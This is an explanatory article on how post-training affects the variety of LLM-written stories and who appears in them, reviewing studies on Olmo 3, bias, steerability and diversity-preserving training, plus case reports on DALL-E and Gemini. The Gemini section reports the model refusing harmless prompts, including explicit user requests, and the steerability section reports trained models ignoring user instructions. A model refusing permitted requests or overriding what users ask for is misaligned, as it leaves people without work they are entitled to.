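A story's first half fixes its characters, setting and situation, so continuations can't show how much a model would vary these on its own. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) had models respond to whole requests instead. They used 13 checkpoints of the smaller, 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 and 15 kinds of task, including summaries, mathematics, code, questions about values and creative writing. Each checkpoint answered each prompt 16 times. They measured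 variety mainly by the average difference in meaning between pairs of answers to the same prompt.

The checkpoints come from three lines of training that start from the same base model. Think reasons at length before answering, and Instruct answers directly. Both went through SFT, DPO and RLVR. In the RL-Zero line, the developers applied reinforcement learning to the base model without SFT or DPO. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety, averaged over the 15 tasks.

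| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Creative writing started with the most variety of any task. Karouzos and colleagues used 500 prompts from WritingPrompts, a collection of story premises and stories from Reddit. They calculated the effective number of different stories among the 16, which is 1 if they are identical and 16 if they are completely unrelated. The base model scored 6.9, and the finished Think and Instruct models both scored about 2.6. But when GPT-4.1-mini judged pairs of stories, it preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. The RL-Zero models kept nearly all the variety and won only about half of their comparisons.

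Both results can be true because the judge compared only two stories at a time. It didn't see the other 15, so it couldn't penalise a model for writing much the same thing each time. Preference tuning uses the same kind of comparison, so it doesn't penalise repetition across conversations either. The base model is also easy to beat, and some of its 6.9 "different stories" may count as different because they are not stories.

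For tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues separated useful narrowing from other losses of variety by measuring variety only among correct answers. On one set of coding problems, less than 10% of the loss of variety remained after this filter, so most of the lost variety had been in wrong answers. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the loss remained. This filter doesn't work for stories, because a story about a plumber isn't correct or incorrect.

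Between the base model and the finished Think model, a measure of varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while variety of meaning fell by more than half. The base model's low wording score probably reflects repetitive text. In a separate test of logical consistency, the tuned stories still contradicted one another on the facts. The finished model may change the characters' jobs, the weather and the wording while telling a similar kind of story.

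### Why the data matters more than the method

The Think and Instruct lines used the same sequence of methods, but the first two rows of the table differ in where the models lost variety. Think lost nearly everything at SFT, while Instruct lost a substantial share at DPO. The methods therefore don't determine how much variety a model loses at each stage.

The lines differ most clearly in their SFT data. Think learned from about 2.3 million examples of reasoning and answers from just two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Instruct's 2.2 million examples came from a wider range of sources, including three generations of OpenAI's GPT models. A model that imitates two other models can be expected to pick up their narrow range of answers.

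Instruct's SFT stage started from the Think model after SFT, rather than from the base model. That Think model had already lost 62% of the base model's variety, and training on the broader examples reduced the loss to 38%. SFT therefore doesn't necessarily narrow a model's output. The recovery was smaller for stories, where the loss fell from 56% to 49%.

DPO's small effect on Think fits the theory that preference tuning raises probabilities to a power. With a power of 2, a 70–30 split between two answers becomes about 84–16, but a 99–1 split only becomes 99.99–0.01. DPO therefore changes little once SFT has concentrated a model on one kind of answer.

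Another possible explanation is that writing out its reasoning makes Think settle on the obvious answer. Karouzos and colleagues tested this by making the Think models skip the reasoning. Accuracy fell on hard problems, and variety generally did not recover. Stories were a partial exception. Their variety rose from 37% of the base model's level to 45%, perhaps because the model plans its stories along similar lines when it reasons first.

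It is unclear whether the number of teachers caused the difference, because the two lines also had different starting points at SFT and different preference pairs at DPO, and nobody varied one of these factors while holding the others fixed. Karouzos and colleagues say only that the location of the loss "co-varies with data composition". Broader data also did not preserve much variety by the end of training, as both lines kept about a third of the base model's variety on average and 37% for stories. The researchers recommend drawing SFT examples from several differently trained models, but they expect that raising the final level of variety will also require changing the training objective.

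### Which stage is responsible

The two studies agree that RLVR has little effect on stories. This is a little surprising, since Olmo 3's reinforcement learning has no penalty for moving away from the starting model, so in theory its output could concentrate without limit. In the Instruct line, reinforcement learning did remove 37% of the base model's variety on school mathematics problems, where it had answers to reward, but most of its rewards had nothing to do with fiction.

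The studies seem to disagree about SFT and DPO. The table shows how much of the base model's variety remained after each stage.

| What varies | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meaning of stories from one prompt, Think 7B | 44% | 38% | 37% |
| Meaning of stories from one prompt, Instruct 7B | 51% | 42% | 37% |
| Style of continuations of one New Yorker opening, Instruct 32B | 83% | 37% | 43% |

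SFT accounts for most of the loss in the top two rows and DPO for most of it in the bottom one. But Karouzos and colleagues compared what whole stories are about, while Li and colleagues compared the style of continuations whose subject was already set. SFT may mostly narrow the content of stories, and DPO how the model tells them. The result could also come from temperature, which was 0.6 in one study and 1.2 in the other. A low temperature makes a model return to its most likely story more often, so a moderate narrowing at SFT would look more severe. Applying both measures to the same set of stories, at several temperatures, would settle this.

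Earlier research tended to attribute the loss of variety to one method. Karouzos and colleagues cite three such studies. Peeperkorn and colleagues found the steepest loss at DPO in narrative writing, O'Mahony and colleagues pointed to the reward step in creative tasks, and Dang and colleagues pointed to SFT in reasoning. Each may have been right about the models they tested. A stage can only remove variety that earlier stages left in place, so the same DPO run could look like the main cause in one model and a minor cause in another.

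In Olmo 3, SFT and DPO both reduce the variety of stories, in proportions that depend on the SFT data, and RLVR adds almost nothing to the loss. About half of the variety was gone before the model saw any preference data. Off-topic text may have inflated the base model's score, but it is unlikely to account for all of that drop. DPO then nearly halved the share of surprise and curiosity while the prompt stayed the same.

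This finding may not apply to commercial chatbots. Olmo 3's developers built many of their preference pairs by contrasting a strong model's responses with a weak one's, whereas a company may collect millions of human judgements. A company could also devote much more of its reinforcement learning to creative writing, with a model scoring each story, and that last stage might then matter a great deal.

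### Who appears at each stage

A loss of variety doesn't show whether a particular group has disappeared from the stories. Sixteen nearly identical stories could all be about a female plumber, or all about a male one. Karouzos and colleagues note that their measures can detect that answers have become more alike but not whose perspectives have gone, and they call for tests aimed at demographic and cultural groups.

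*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) counts characters by gender at successive training checkpoints. Olmo's base and post-trained checkpoints wrote narratives about people in various occupations, and another language model labelled each person as male, female or not stated. The paper estimates the effect of each post-training stage relative to the base model, separately for profiles coded as male and as female.

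As in the study of continuations, differences between the prompts complicate the comparison. The base model received a first-person description that stopped where the narrative began, while the post-trained checkpoints received an instruction. A first-person narrator may have less reason to mention a gender, so a change between the base model and SFT could come from the wording of the prompts. Differences between the post-trained checkpoints are safer evidence.

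The researchers also examined the dataset that Olmo 3's developers used for SFT on the Instruct line. It mentions all 284 occupations they looked for, and the people in most of those occupations are predominantly male. A model that imitated this dataset would write about men in most jobs. Audits have found that many commercial chatbots instead write mostly about women when asked for a character with an occupation. If those chatbots' SFT data resembles Olmo 3's, the skew toward women must come from something else, such as preference tuning or a deliberate policy.

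That inference has the same weakness as the search for lighthouse keepers. The count covers every mention of an occupation, including texts in which a user had already specified the person's gender or was writing about a real person. Responses to requests like "a story about a plumber" could have a very different gender balance.

No comparable count by training stage seems to exist for ethnicity, so the stage at which White people become rare in generated profiles is unknown.

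### How post-training changes the portrayal of a group

Other studies compare training stages by how a model portrays a group, regardless of how often the group appears. *The Root Shapes the Fruit* (2024) covers Llama and Pythia models, including base models and versions trained with SFT alone, DPO alone, or SFT followed by DPO. This design is more informative than a single sequence of checkpoints because it shows how DPO changes both a base model and an SFT model.

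Researchers measured the gap in negative portrayals between gender-diverse people and others. The gap usually narrowed when they applied DPO directly to a base model, but widened when they applied it after SFT had produced a biased model. This dependence on the starting model agrees with what happens to variety in Olmo 3, although a model could portray gender-diverse people better without including them in more of its stories.

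Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, tested whether preference tuning changes a model's attitude to Black Americans. They distinguished overt bias, which appears when the prompt names a racial group, from covert bias, which appears when the prompt gives only a way of speaking. To measure covert bias, they used tweets in African American English and versions with the same meaning in Standard American English. They put each tweet into a frame such as "He says '…'. He is" and recorded how likely the model was to continue with words like "brilliant". The score for a trait is

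association = average of ln(probability after the African American English text / probability after the Standard American English text)

A positive score means the model associates the trait more with African American English, and an unbiased model would score zero on every trait.

Researchers trained Llama 3 8B with DPO and two other preference methods, using a dataset of judgements about helpful and harmless answers. Before this training, the model associated very favourable and very unfavourable traits with African American English and neutral ones with Standard American English. This pattern largely remained after all three methods, and also when the researchers trained for longer, used other preference datasets, or translated the data into African American English. Mistral, a different base model, started with a different pattern and mostly kept it. Overt bias changed more easily than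 these associations did.

SFT before DPO made the associations harder to change, which Barnhart and colleagues describe as SFT calcifying the model's biases. In the test with matched tweets, DPO applied directly to the base model changed the scores for personality traits by 0.175 on average, or a 19% change in the ratio of probabilities. After SFT on 100,000 examples, the same DPO training changed them by 0.053, or about 5%.

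If generated stories behave the same way, post-training could change which groups a model mentions without changing what it associates with them. That would fit the audits in which women appeared more often but were still described with the same stereotypes. This link is tentative because Barnhart and colleagues measured the next word after a tweet and did not generate stories.

Their training was also light by commercial standards. They updated only a small set of added parameters in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the preference data was not about dialect. After Meta's far more extensive post-training, Llama 3 Instruct's associations depended less on how favourable a trait was, but the model now linked nearly all traits, good and bad, with Standard American English. Extensive post-training can evidently change covert associations, though here it did not make them neutral.

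## Training experiments: changing the signal on purpose

An experimenter can separate the effect of a training method from that of its data by training several copies of the same model and varying one part of the training. Comparing checkpoints cannot separate the two effects.

### Training toward one side of a disagreement

Dierking and colleagues trained models to take one side of disagreements in which both sides are reasonable. They used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two possible answers. Each question falls under one of six dimensions of cultural values, such as individualism versus collectivism. One asks whether to plan a trip in advance or leave the itinerary open, a choice that depends on how comfortable people are with uncertainty. For each model and training setting, the team trained 12 copies, one toward each side of each dimension. They applied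 SFT to Llama 3.1, Gemma 4 and GPT-4.1 mini, RLHF to Llama 3.1, and DPO to GPT-4.1 mini.

The two copies for each dimension trained on the same questions and differed only in the favoured answer. Before training, the two copies favour their assigned sides on 50% of questions on average, because any initial leaning counts for one copy and against the other.

The effect extended beyond the training questions. The team had held back every question about work and family, along with a third of the questions on other topics. After SFT, Llama 3.1 favoured the trained side on 99% of the held-back questions about work and family and on 100% of the others. Its free-form answers shifted too. Another language model rated them on a seven-point scale, where 4 is balanced and 7 is fully on the trained side, and the average rose from 4.0 to 6.1.

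Stories might change in the same way. If example answers about school and leisure consistently put the group before the individual, the model might write more plots in which someone gives up a private ambition for the good of the village. Dierking and colleagues tested opinions and advice, so nobody yet knows whether the effect extends to fiction.

Real raters rarely agree as completely as these training labels did. For RLHF, the team also flipped the preferred answer on a random 25% or 45% of the training questions. The table gives the percentage of unseen questions on which Llama 3.1 then favoured the trained side. A smaller β means a weaker penalty.

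| Labels flipped | β = 0.2 | β = 0.001 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 52% | 92% |
| 25% | 58% | 93% |
| 45% | 47% | 70% |

Flipping a quarter of the labels made almost no difference under the weak penalty. The reward models had learned to favor the majority's side in general, scoring it higher on at least 92% of the training questions, including many labeled for the other side. With 45% of the labels flipped, the scores of the two answers typically differed by 0.01 or less, but the default still moved.

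The table does not show how much training magnified the majority. A question counts for the trained side even if that side leads only narrowly, so the 70% is not comparable with the 55–45 split in the labels. The RLHF results are also less certain than the SFT ones because the models trained without flipped labels assigned, on average, at most 41% of next-token probability to the answer letters A and B. The scores therefore leave out most of what those models might have written.

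### Whether users can still ask for something else

A developer can defend a chosen default by pointing out that users can override it, for example by asking for a story about a male plumber. This defence depends on the model following such requests, and training that sets a default can also make the model less responsive to them.

Dierking and colleagues described one side of a dimension as a principle, told the model to follow it without exception, and then did the same for the other side. A question counted as steerable only if the model chose the requested answer both times. For Llama 3.1, 88% of unseen questions were steerable before training, 27% after 48 steps of SFT and 0.9% at the end of training. By then the model gave the trained answer almost regardless of the instruction.

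The loss was much smaller in free-form answers. When the instruction called for the untrained side, the average rating fell from 6.3 to 5.1, on a scale where 7 means full compliance and 4 means the answer ignored the instruction. Writing a story is more like giving a free-form answer than choosing between A and B, so the 0.9% figure probably overstates the risk for fiction. A request for a male plumber is also easier to follow than a request to reason from different values.

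The strength of the training also affects steerability. With DPO, GPT-4.1 mini's default moved almost entirely to the trained side at every setting. Its steerability stayed above 80% at β = 2 but fell below 25% at β = 0.05, a value within the range developers typically use. A developer can thus choose a default and keep most of the steerability, but perhaps not with the usual settings.

To test whether a model that ignores an instruction can still identify the answer it calls for, the researchers gave the models a principle and asked which of two answers matched it. Llama 3.1 got this right for both sides on 76% of questions before SFT and 11% afterwards. On most of the questions where steering failed, the model also failed to recognise the matching answer.

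The team then trained the final Llama 3.1 copies on this recognition task alone. Recognition rose to 94% and steerability to 95%, higher than before any training, while the default stayed on the trained side for 90% of questions. Free-form steerability also rose above its original level. This supports the defence of chosen defaults, because a short extra round of training repaired most of the damage and largely kept the default.

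But the repair was uneven across the 12 copies. One kept its trained default on only 35% of questions, and another gave usable free-form answers only 21% of the time. The recognition and steering prompts were also worded similarly, which may have helped one skill carry over to the other.

### Who the raters are and how developers combine their ratings

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues varied who supplied the ratings. They recruited 1,095 participants in the United States and Germany. Each participant rated five chatbot answers to prompts about gender, scoring every answer on toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities, which produced 27,375 ratings. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them about 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them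 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did.

The team then used DPO to train versions of seven models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups, and had GPT-4o-mini score the models' answers. Toxicity scores were 3.5 percentage points lower after training on women's ratings than on men's. Emotional-awareness scores were 4.9 points higher after training on liberals' ratings than on conservatives', and 4.6 points higher after training on White participants' ratings than on Black participants'. In all three comparisons, the better-scoring models were trained on ratings from the group that had judged the original answers more harshly, possibly because harsher ratings identify more faults for training to correct.

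The rule the team used to combine the ratings had a larger effect. The table shows how much each rule reduced toxicity compared with the model before this training.

| Ratings used for training | Reduction in toxicity, in points |
| --- | --- |
| Every rating | 24.2 |
| Average rating for each answer | 22.9 |
| Majority vote | 15.8 |
| One rater's rating for each answer | 14.6 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | 3.9 |

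Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information. The amount of data may also explain part of the result. Keeping every rating gave the models about three times as many examples as keeping one per answer, and raters agreed completely on only about 15% of answers. But quantity can't explain all of it, because averaging also leaves one label per answer and did nearly as well as keeping every rating.

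The choice of scale and training method also affected how much toxicity fell. Using a five-point scale reduced it by 24.2 points, compared with 19.8 for a two-point scale. When the team trained for toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO reduced toxicity by 15.9 points. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several sampled answers with one another, reduced it by 2.0 points.

Replacing a majority vote with the full set of ratings changed toxicity by 8.4 points, more than twice as much as replacing men's ratings with women's. A company could choose a voting rule or a rating scale without thinking about any social group. The study did not count characters, so it cannot show whether changing the raters would also change who appears in stories. Running the plumber prompt on the models trained on women's and men's ratings would test this directly.

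### Training for variety

Several research teams have changed preference tuning so that it reduces variety less. The ordinary KL penalty both keeps the outputs probable under the starting model and keeps them spread out. Slocum and colleagues control these effects separately in a method they call Soft Preference Learning. It maximises

average reward + α × entropy − β × cross-entropy with the starting model

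Entropy again measures variety, and cross-entropy is higher when the model writes text that the starting model would rarely produce. If α equals β, this is the ordinary objective. Raising α flattens the distribution over whole texts, and at α = 1 the optimum nearly reproduces the raters' split if β is small.

In one example, the researchers asked for a two-sentence story about a doctor and a close family member. The model trained with ordinary DPO repeatedly called the doctor Amelia. Raising the sampling temperature to 1.4 varied the stories but put non-words and fragments of code into some. Soft Preference Learning with α set to twice β also varied the names, with far fewer errors. The doctor is still a woman in both stories the paper prints from this method, so the names can vary without the doctor's sex varying.

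Quality fell as α rose further, though the text never became mostly nonsense. Slocum and colleagues got their best results with α between β and 1, where the model gave better answers but no longer matched the raters' split exactly.

Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, worked directly with fiction. Their data came from a Reddit forum where many people write stories from the same premise and readers vote on them. For each story, they calculated a deviation δ, the average distance in meaning, style or both from the other stories written for that premise. They rescaled these values so that the average is 1 and the most typical story gets 0. They then multiplied the usual DPO loss for each pair by the δ of the preferred story:

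loss = −δ × ln σ(β × ln(ratio for preferred story) − β × ln(ratio for rejected story))

Each ratio is a story's new probability divided by its starting probability. σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Because of the multiplication, a good story unlike the others affects the model more than a good but typical one.

Llama 3.1 8B trained this way wrote stories nearly as varied as the human ones, with quality scores close to those of GPT-4o. The Decoder's *Midjourney develops new method to improve LLMs creative writing range*, a news article, reports that variety rose by 23% while the quality score fell by 5%. In one premise, someone asks a new king why he is shaking. GPT-4o wrote three stories about anxious new rulers and one about a newly promoted manager. The new model's characters were a president, a couple sheltering from a storm, a child who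 goes diving and a young bear prince.

Five of the paper's authors also compared sets of four story summaries without knowing which model had written them. They judged the new model's set more varied than GPT-4o's every time, and preferred its best story 68% of the time, compared with 24% for GPT-4o. When they compared the new method with ordinary DPO on the same data, they judged the new method more varied by 62% to 26%, with no significant difference in quality. An outside panel reading full stories might have had different preferences.

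Some of the improvement over GPT-4o came from the data. Ordinary DPO on the Reddit stories also produced more variety than GPT-4o, probably because the model had learned from many people's responses to each premise. The method depends on having many responses per premise. When Chung and colleagues allowed at most four stories per premise, quality fell, apparently because too many pairs had a δ of zero and contributed nothing to training. Setting a minimum δ of 0.1 restored the quality but lost some of the variety.

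*Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps the DPO loss but changes how the preference pairs are chosen. The method, DivPO, samples many answers from the model and scores their quality. The preferred answer in a pair is the most unusual of the high-scoring answers, and the rejected one is the most typical of the low-scoring answers.

In one test, each model invented 10,000 people, giving each a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. Llama 3.1 8B chose the name Astrid more than 10% of the time. The table gives the number of different names, cities and occupations as a percentage of the valid results. The trained models learned from fresh samples throughout training.

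| Model | First names | Cities | Occupations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 2.6% | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B before this training | 30.5% | 13.8% | 27.9% |
| After ordinary DPO | 11.6% | 3.2% | 10.8% |
| After DivPO | 52.0% | 45.4% | 65.0% |

The quality scores hardly differed. In a second test, the models suggested five keywords for a story with a given title. DivPO's keywords were 74.6% more varied than those from ordinary DPO, but their quality score was 6.4% lower. Lanchantin and colleagues can adjust this trade-off by changing the score an answer needs to qualify as the preferred one.

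Measures of variety can miss repetition that a reader would notice. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a 2026 workshop paper, found that the emotional arcs and openings of stories still became less varied after training with methods designed to preserve diversity. Most earlier tests had measured only differences in wording or overall meaning.

Preference tuning may also come too late to restore all the lost variety, since Olmo 3's stories had already lost about half of it by the end of SFT. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) describes a method that starts earlier. It trains the base model further on varied creative writing, then uses the difference in parameters between the developer's own base and post-trained models to restore the ability to follow instructions.

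None of these methods is designed to match a base rate. After DivPO, roughly 10,000 invented people had about 6,500 different occupations. In a real population, many people share the same few jobs, and far more are born in large cities than in villages. Favouring rare answers pushes towards equal frequencies, which would eventually make lighthouse keepers as common as nurses. Soft Preference Learning at α = 1 approaches the split in raters' preferences, but if raters prefer stories about women 55% of the time, that doesn't show what share of plumbers are women.

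### Training toward a written target

To match a particular mix, a developer has to specify it. Dierking and colleagues' stance-distribution matching adds a second penalty to the ordinary objective:

average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ starting model) − λ × KL(output mix ‖ target mix)

The output mix is how often each perspective appears in the model's answers. The developer specifies a target mix, and the weight λ sets how strictly training enforces it. (As with β, the paper uses the inverse of λ.) The same mathematics works if we replace perspectives with the sex of a character.

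The new penalty changes how often each group appears, without changing the relative probabilities of stories within a group. At the optimum, if ordinary tuning would make one story about a woman plumber twice as likely as another, it stays twice as likely. A group's share becomes

new share ∝ (share after ordinary tuning)^(β/(λ + β)) × (target share)^(λ/(λ + β))

The exponents add up to 1, so the result is a compromise between the target and the share that ordinary tuning would produce. A larger λ brings the result closer to the target.

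Suppose again that the starting model makes 10% of its plumbers women, and raters choose the woman's story 55 times in 100. The table gives the optimal share of women under different objectives, using the weights from Dierking and colleagues' experiments (β = 0.01, and λ = 1 for stance-distribution matching).

| Objective | Women among generated plumbers |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary preference tuning | over 99.99% |
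| Soft Preference Learning, α = 1 | 54% |
| Stance-distribution matching, target 3.1% | 3.8% |
| Stance-distribution matching, target 40% | 44% |
| Stance-distribution matching, target 50% | 54% |

Matching a target barely reduces raters' satisfaction when they care little about the feature. In this example, raters would choose a story about a woman over an otherwise similar story about a man just 55 times in 100, so even the 3.1% target would reduce their satisfaction only slightly. If they chose the story about a woman 90 times in 100, the same target would reduce it much more.

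The method can only estimate the output mix. A language model identifies which prompts involve the chosen dimension and rates each answer on a seven-point scale from one side of that dimension to the other. Training then increases the reward for positions that are rarer than the target and reduces it for those that are more common.

Dierking and colleagues ran two experiments, each rewarding one side of one dimension while setting a target mix for another. Divergence from the target fell from 0.58 to 0.24 in the first run, where the target covered attitudes to authority, and from 1.12 to 0.67 in the second, where it covered individualism. The second run improved proportionally less, partly because many of its questions also involved the rewarded dimension. On the rewarded dimensions, the default probability of the favoured side still rose, from 43% to 97% in the first run and from 82% to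 91% in the second.

These runs show that training can combine a reward with a target mix, though neither run reached its target. They didn't score writing quality separately, so any loss in quality is unknown. It is also unclear whether the models remained steerable.

The practical version can also fail for characters with jobs, because it compares the target with the mix pooled over all relevant prompts. It pools them because measuring each prompt separately would take many more samples. If the target were 50% women across all occupations, a model could meet it by making every plumber a man and every nurse a woman. To prevent this exaggeration, a developer would need a target for each occupation and enough samples to check it.

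Developers can also set the mix of outputs without training for any other reward. Dierking and colleagues describe earlier methods from Khalifa and colleagues and from Smith and colleagues that can set a figure, such as the share of outputs containing a male name, while changing the model as little as possible. These methods suit a developer who is content with the model's writing and wants to correct only who appears in it.

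All of these methods require someone to choose a target first. Stance-distribution matching would work equally well with a target of 3.1%, 40% or 50% women plumbers, and Dierking and colleagues leave how to choose among such targets to future work.

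## Case reports and rules: what developers and governments have chosen

The best-documented cases of deliberate steering involve three image generators that OpenAI and Google released between 2022 and 2024. Both companies announced that they wanted the people in their pictures to be more varied, and users could easily check the results. Newer models have since replaced all three.

### DALL-E 2: two corrections with different targets

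OpenAI corrected its image generator DALL-E 2 twice in 2022. One correction addressed a side effect of filtering violent and sexual pictures out of the training data. OpenAI found that the filtering had "created or amplified the model's biases towards certain demographics". Given the prompt "a ceo", a model trained on the unfiltered data drew more men than women, while one trained on the filtered data drew almost only men.

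A filter for sexual content can do this because many of the pictures it removes are of women. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), a safety report on the next version, gives two possible reasons. Public image collections may contain more sexualised pictures of women, and the filter may have learned to flag women too readily.

OpenAI wanted the filtered model to be no more biased than the unfiltered one, so in training it gave extra weight to the kinds of picture that the filter had made rarer. In effect, it aimed to match the original data, including any imbalance already there, and did not try to make half of the chief executives in generated pictures women.

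The other correction aimed at a different population. ForkLog's *OpenAI reduces bias and enhances safety in DALL-E 2* dates OpenAI's announcement of it to 18 July 2022. The technique applied to prompts that describe a person without mentioning race or gender, such as "firefighter", and OpenAI said the pictures would now "more accurately reflect the diversity of the world's population". The company applied it "at the system level", which suggests that it changed the software around the model rather than retraining the model, but it gave no further details.

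As evidence of success, OpenAI reported that users were 12 times more likely to say the images included people of diverse backgrounds. The announcement doesn't give the starting figure, so this could mean a rise from 2% to 24% or from 8% to 96%. The measure also doesn't test the stated aim. About half of the world's people are women and nearly six in ten live in Asia, but users could call a set of images diverse even if its proportions were far below or far above those of the world's population.

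### DALL-E 3: rewriting the user's prompt

OpenAI added DALL-E 3 to ChatGPT in October 2023. This time the company described its method, called prompt rewriting, which works in three steps:

1. The user types a short request, such as "a group of rich people".
2. ChatGPT's language model expands the request into a detailed description, following instructions that OpenAI has written. If the user has left the people undescribed, the language model may add their ethnicity or gender, or simply call them "diverse".
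3. The image model receives the expanded description and draws it.

Rewriting prompts also has an ordinary artistic purpose. Baum and Villasenor (2024) report in *Rendering misrepresentation*, a commentary for the Brookings Institution, a US research organisation, that they asked for a banana. Their prompt was rewritten to call for a ripe, unpeeled banana with a glossy texture on a white background.

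OpenAI added the instructions about people after an early trial produced pictures of mostly white, young and female people. The company wrote that it had "consciously chosen" to show groups more diversely when the user had not specified who was in them. This is an unusually plain statement of deliberate steering, but OpenAI published no target percentages and acknowledged that its choice might not match the population of "every, or even any, specific culture or geographic region".

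In March and April 2024, Baum and Villasenor tested the system and read the rewritten prompts as well as looking at the pictures.

| Request | What the rewritten prompt added about diversity | Pictures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "a group of rich people" | "A diverse group", in the example they print | Slightly fewer than half of 20 showed some variety of skin tone |
| "rich people" | Nothing | Little ethnic variety in a set of 10 |
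| "a successful person" | Nothing about ethnicity, gender or age in any of 20 prompts | All 20 people appeared to be young white men |

The words "a group of" seemed to trigger the instruction. Without them, the image model relied on its own associations. Chance is very unlikely to explain the last row. If the model had depicted successful people as women a third of the time, roughly women's share of US chief executives, a batch of 20 would include no women about once in 3,000 tries.

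The approach in the first row has a different weakness, because the language model could specify a diverse group but the image model determined what that group looked like. Baum and Villasenor noticed a lack of people with Asian ancestry even in the more varied pictures. OpenAI had also found that describing one character could affect how another looked. In one test, a prompt described a guitarist as Asian or African but didn't specify the ethnicity of the violinist beside him. When the guitarist was Asian, the violinist tended to look Asian too, but describing the guitarist as African had no such effect.

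OpenAI also limited the steering to avoid making the system slower and more complicated. It scored different versions on how well their rewritten prompts matched the behaviour it intended, using a scale that is meaningful only for comparing versions. The original instructions scored 60.8 and the revised ones 64.0. Having a second language model rewrite the prompt again raised the score to as much as 77.1, but OpenAI left out that step and launched the version that scored 64.0.

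Prompt rewriting has advantages over training methods that set a target mix. A developer can change the instructions without retraining the model, so prompt rewriting doesn't risk the loss of steerability that Dierking and colleagues found after SFT. Anyone who can read the rewritten prompt can also see part of what shaped the output. When Baum and Villasenor added "diverse and representative" to their own requests, the pictures became more varied.

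The drawback is that the system has to judge every request separately. It must decide whether the picture contains people, which of their features the user left open and whether the setting already determines those features. Early versions of DALL-E 3 sometimes got even the simplest of these decisions wrong, adding people to scenes that had none or giving human characteristics to nonhuman things.

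### Gemini: the aim and the fault

Google's chatbot Gemini began generating pictures of people in early February 2024, using the image model Imagen 2. Later that month it was in the news for pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings and, as Gizmodo (2024) reported, for apparently refusing to draw white people. Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* also described historically inaccurate pictures that often played down or ignored white people. On 22 February Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people.

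The next day Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, published an explanation titled *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Raghavan wrote that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because Gemini has users all over the world, and someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog may want to see that range. But Raghavan said that a user who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical setting, should get what they asked for.

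Raghavan said two things went wrong. The tuning for variety "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Over time, the model also became more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts because it treated them as sensitive.

The pictures of soldiers came from applying a rule for unspecified people to a prompt that had specified them. "A German soldier in 1943" does not mention ethnicity, but the date and the army narrow it down a great deal. A different demographic target would not have prevented this kind of error if the rule still ignored the date. Matching the present population of Germany would have put people from recent immigrant families in wartime uniforms, and an equal split between the sexes would have made half of the infantry women.

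The episode therefore doesn't show whether the aim was good. A developer could teach the system to recognise historical settings and still have it show a wide range of people walking dogs. Even if it depicted every Viking accurately, someone who thinks the dog walkers should match the local population would object to that range.

It is also harder to tell what a prompt specifies than the Viking example suggests. Baum and Villasenor argue that realistic pictures of a street in Reykjavik and a street in Tokyo need to reflect each city's ethnic mix. These prompts imply a population without describing a person. "A plumber" also implies a population if we assume a country, which raises the disagreement over base rates again.

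The refusals were a failure of steerability, since users had explicitly asked for white people. According to Raghavan, this was also a change nobody at Google wanted. If he is right, Gemini combined deliberate steering with an accidental shift, and users could not have told the two apart from the pictures. His account comes from the company at a time of public embarrassment, and it includes no instructions or training data that would let outsiders check it.

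Google began to allow generated pictures of people again in August 2024, using a newer model, Imagen 3. At first only paying subscribers using English could generate them, and Google still did not allow pictures of children or photorealistic pictures of identifiable people. In March 2025, OpenAI made an image generator built into GPT-4o the default in ChatGPT, replacing DALL-E 3.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

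Text models have had no public failure as vivid as the Vikings, but their developers now publish long descriptions of how the models should behave. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) lists the five values in the 29 October 2026 version of OpenAI's description, the Model Spec: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

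The reported changes include no rule about who should appear in a story. An August 2026 update didn't add one either; according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), it mainly concerned teenagers, false premises and how the models describe their own limits. But *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* asks for good judgement in "situations their instructions don't explicitly address". A request for a story about a plumber leaves almost everything to that judgement.

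The Spec's default of objectivity doesn't help much here. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the default as approaching questions objectively unless the user asks the model to take a side. If a user asks how many US plumbers are women, an objective answer is about 3%. But a story about one woman plumber makes no claim about other plumbers, so objectivity neither requires it nor rules it out.

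It is also unclear how far a model should guess which characters a user would like. OpenAI wants the model to consider past conversations and memories and to adapt its style to users' preferences. It does not want the model to assume a user wants a particular perspective merely because the user might enjoy hearing it. If a character's sex counts as style, the model could learn that a user likes stories about women in the trades and write more of them, but if it counts as perspective, the model should wait for the user to ask.

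People already disagree about what counts as style. When OpenAI retired most of its style rules, it removed guidance such as "love humanity" and "be curious". In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a detailed comparison of the new version with the old, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that these were not matters of style.

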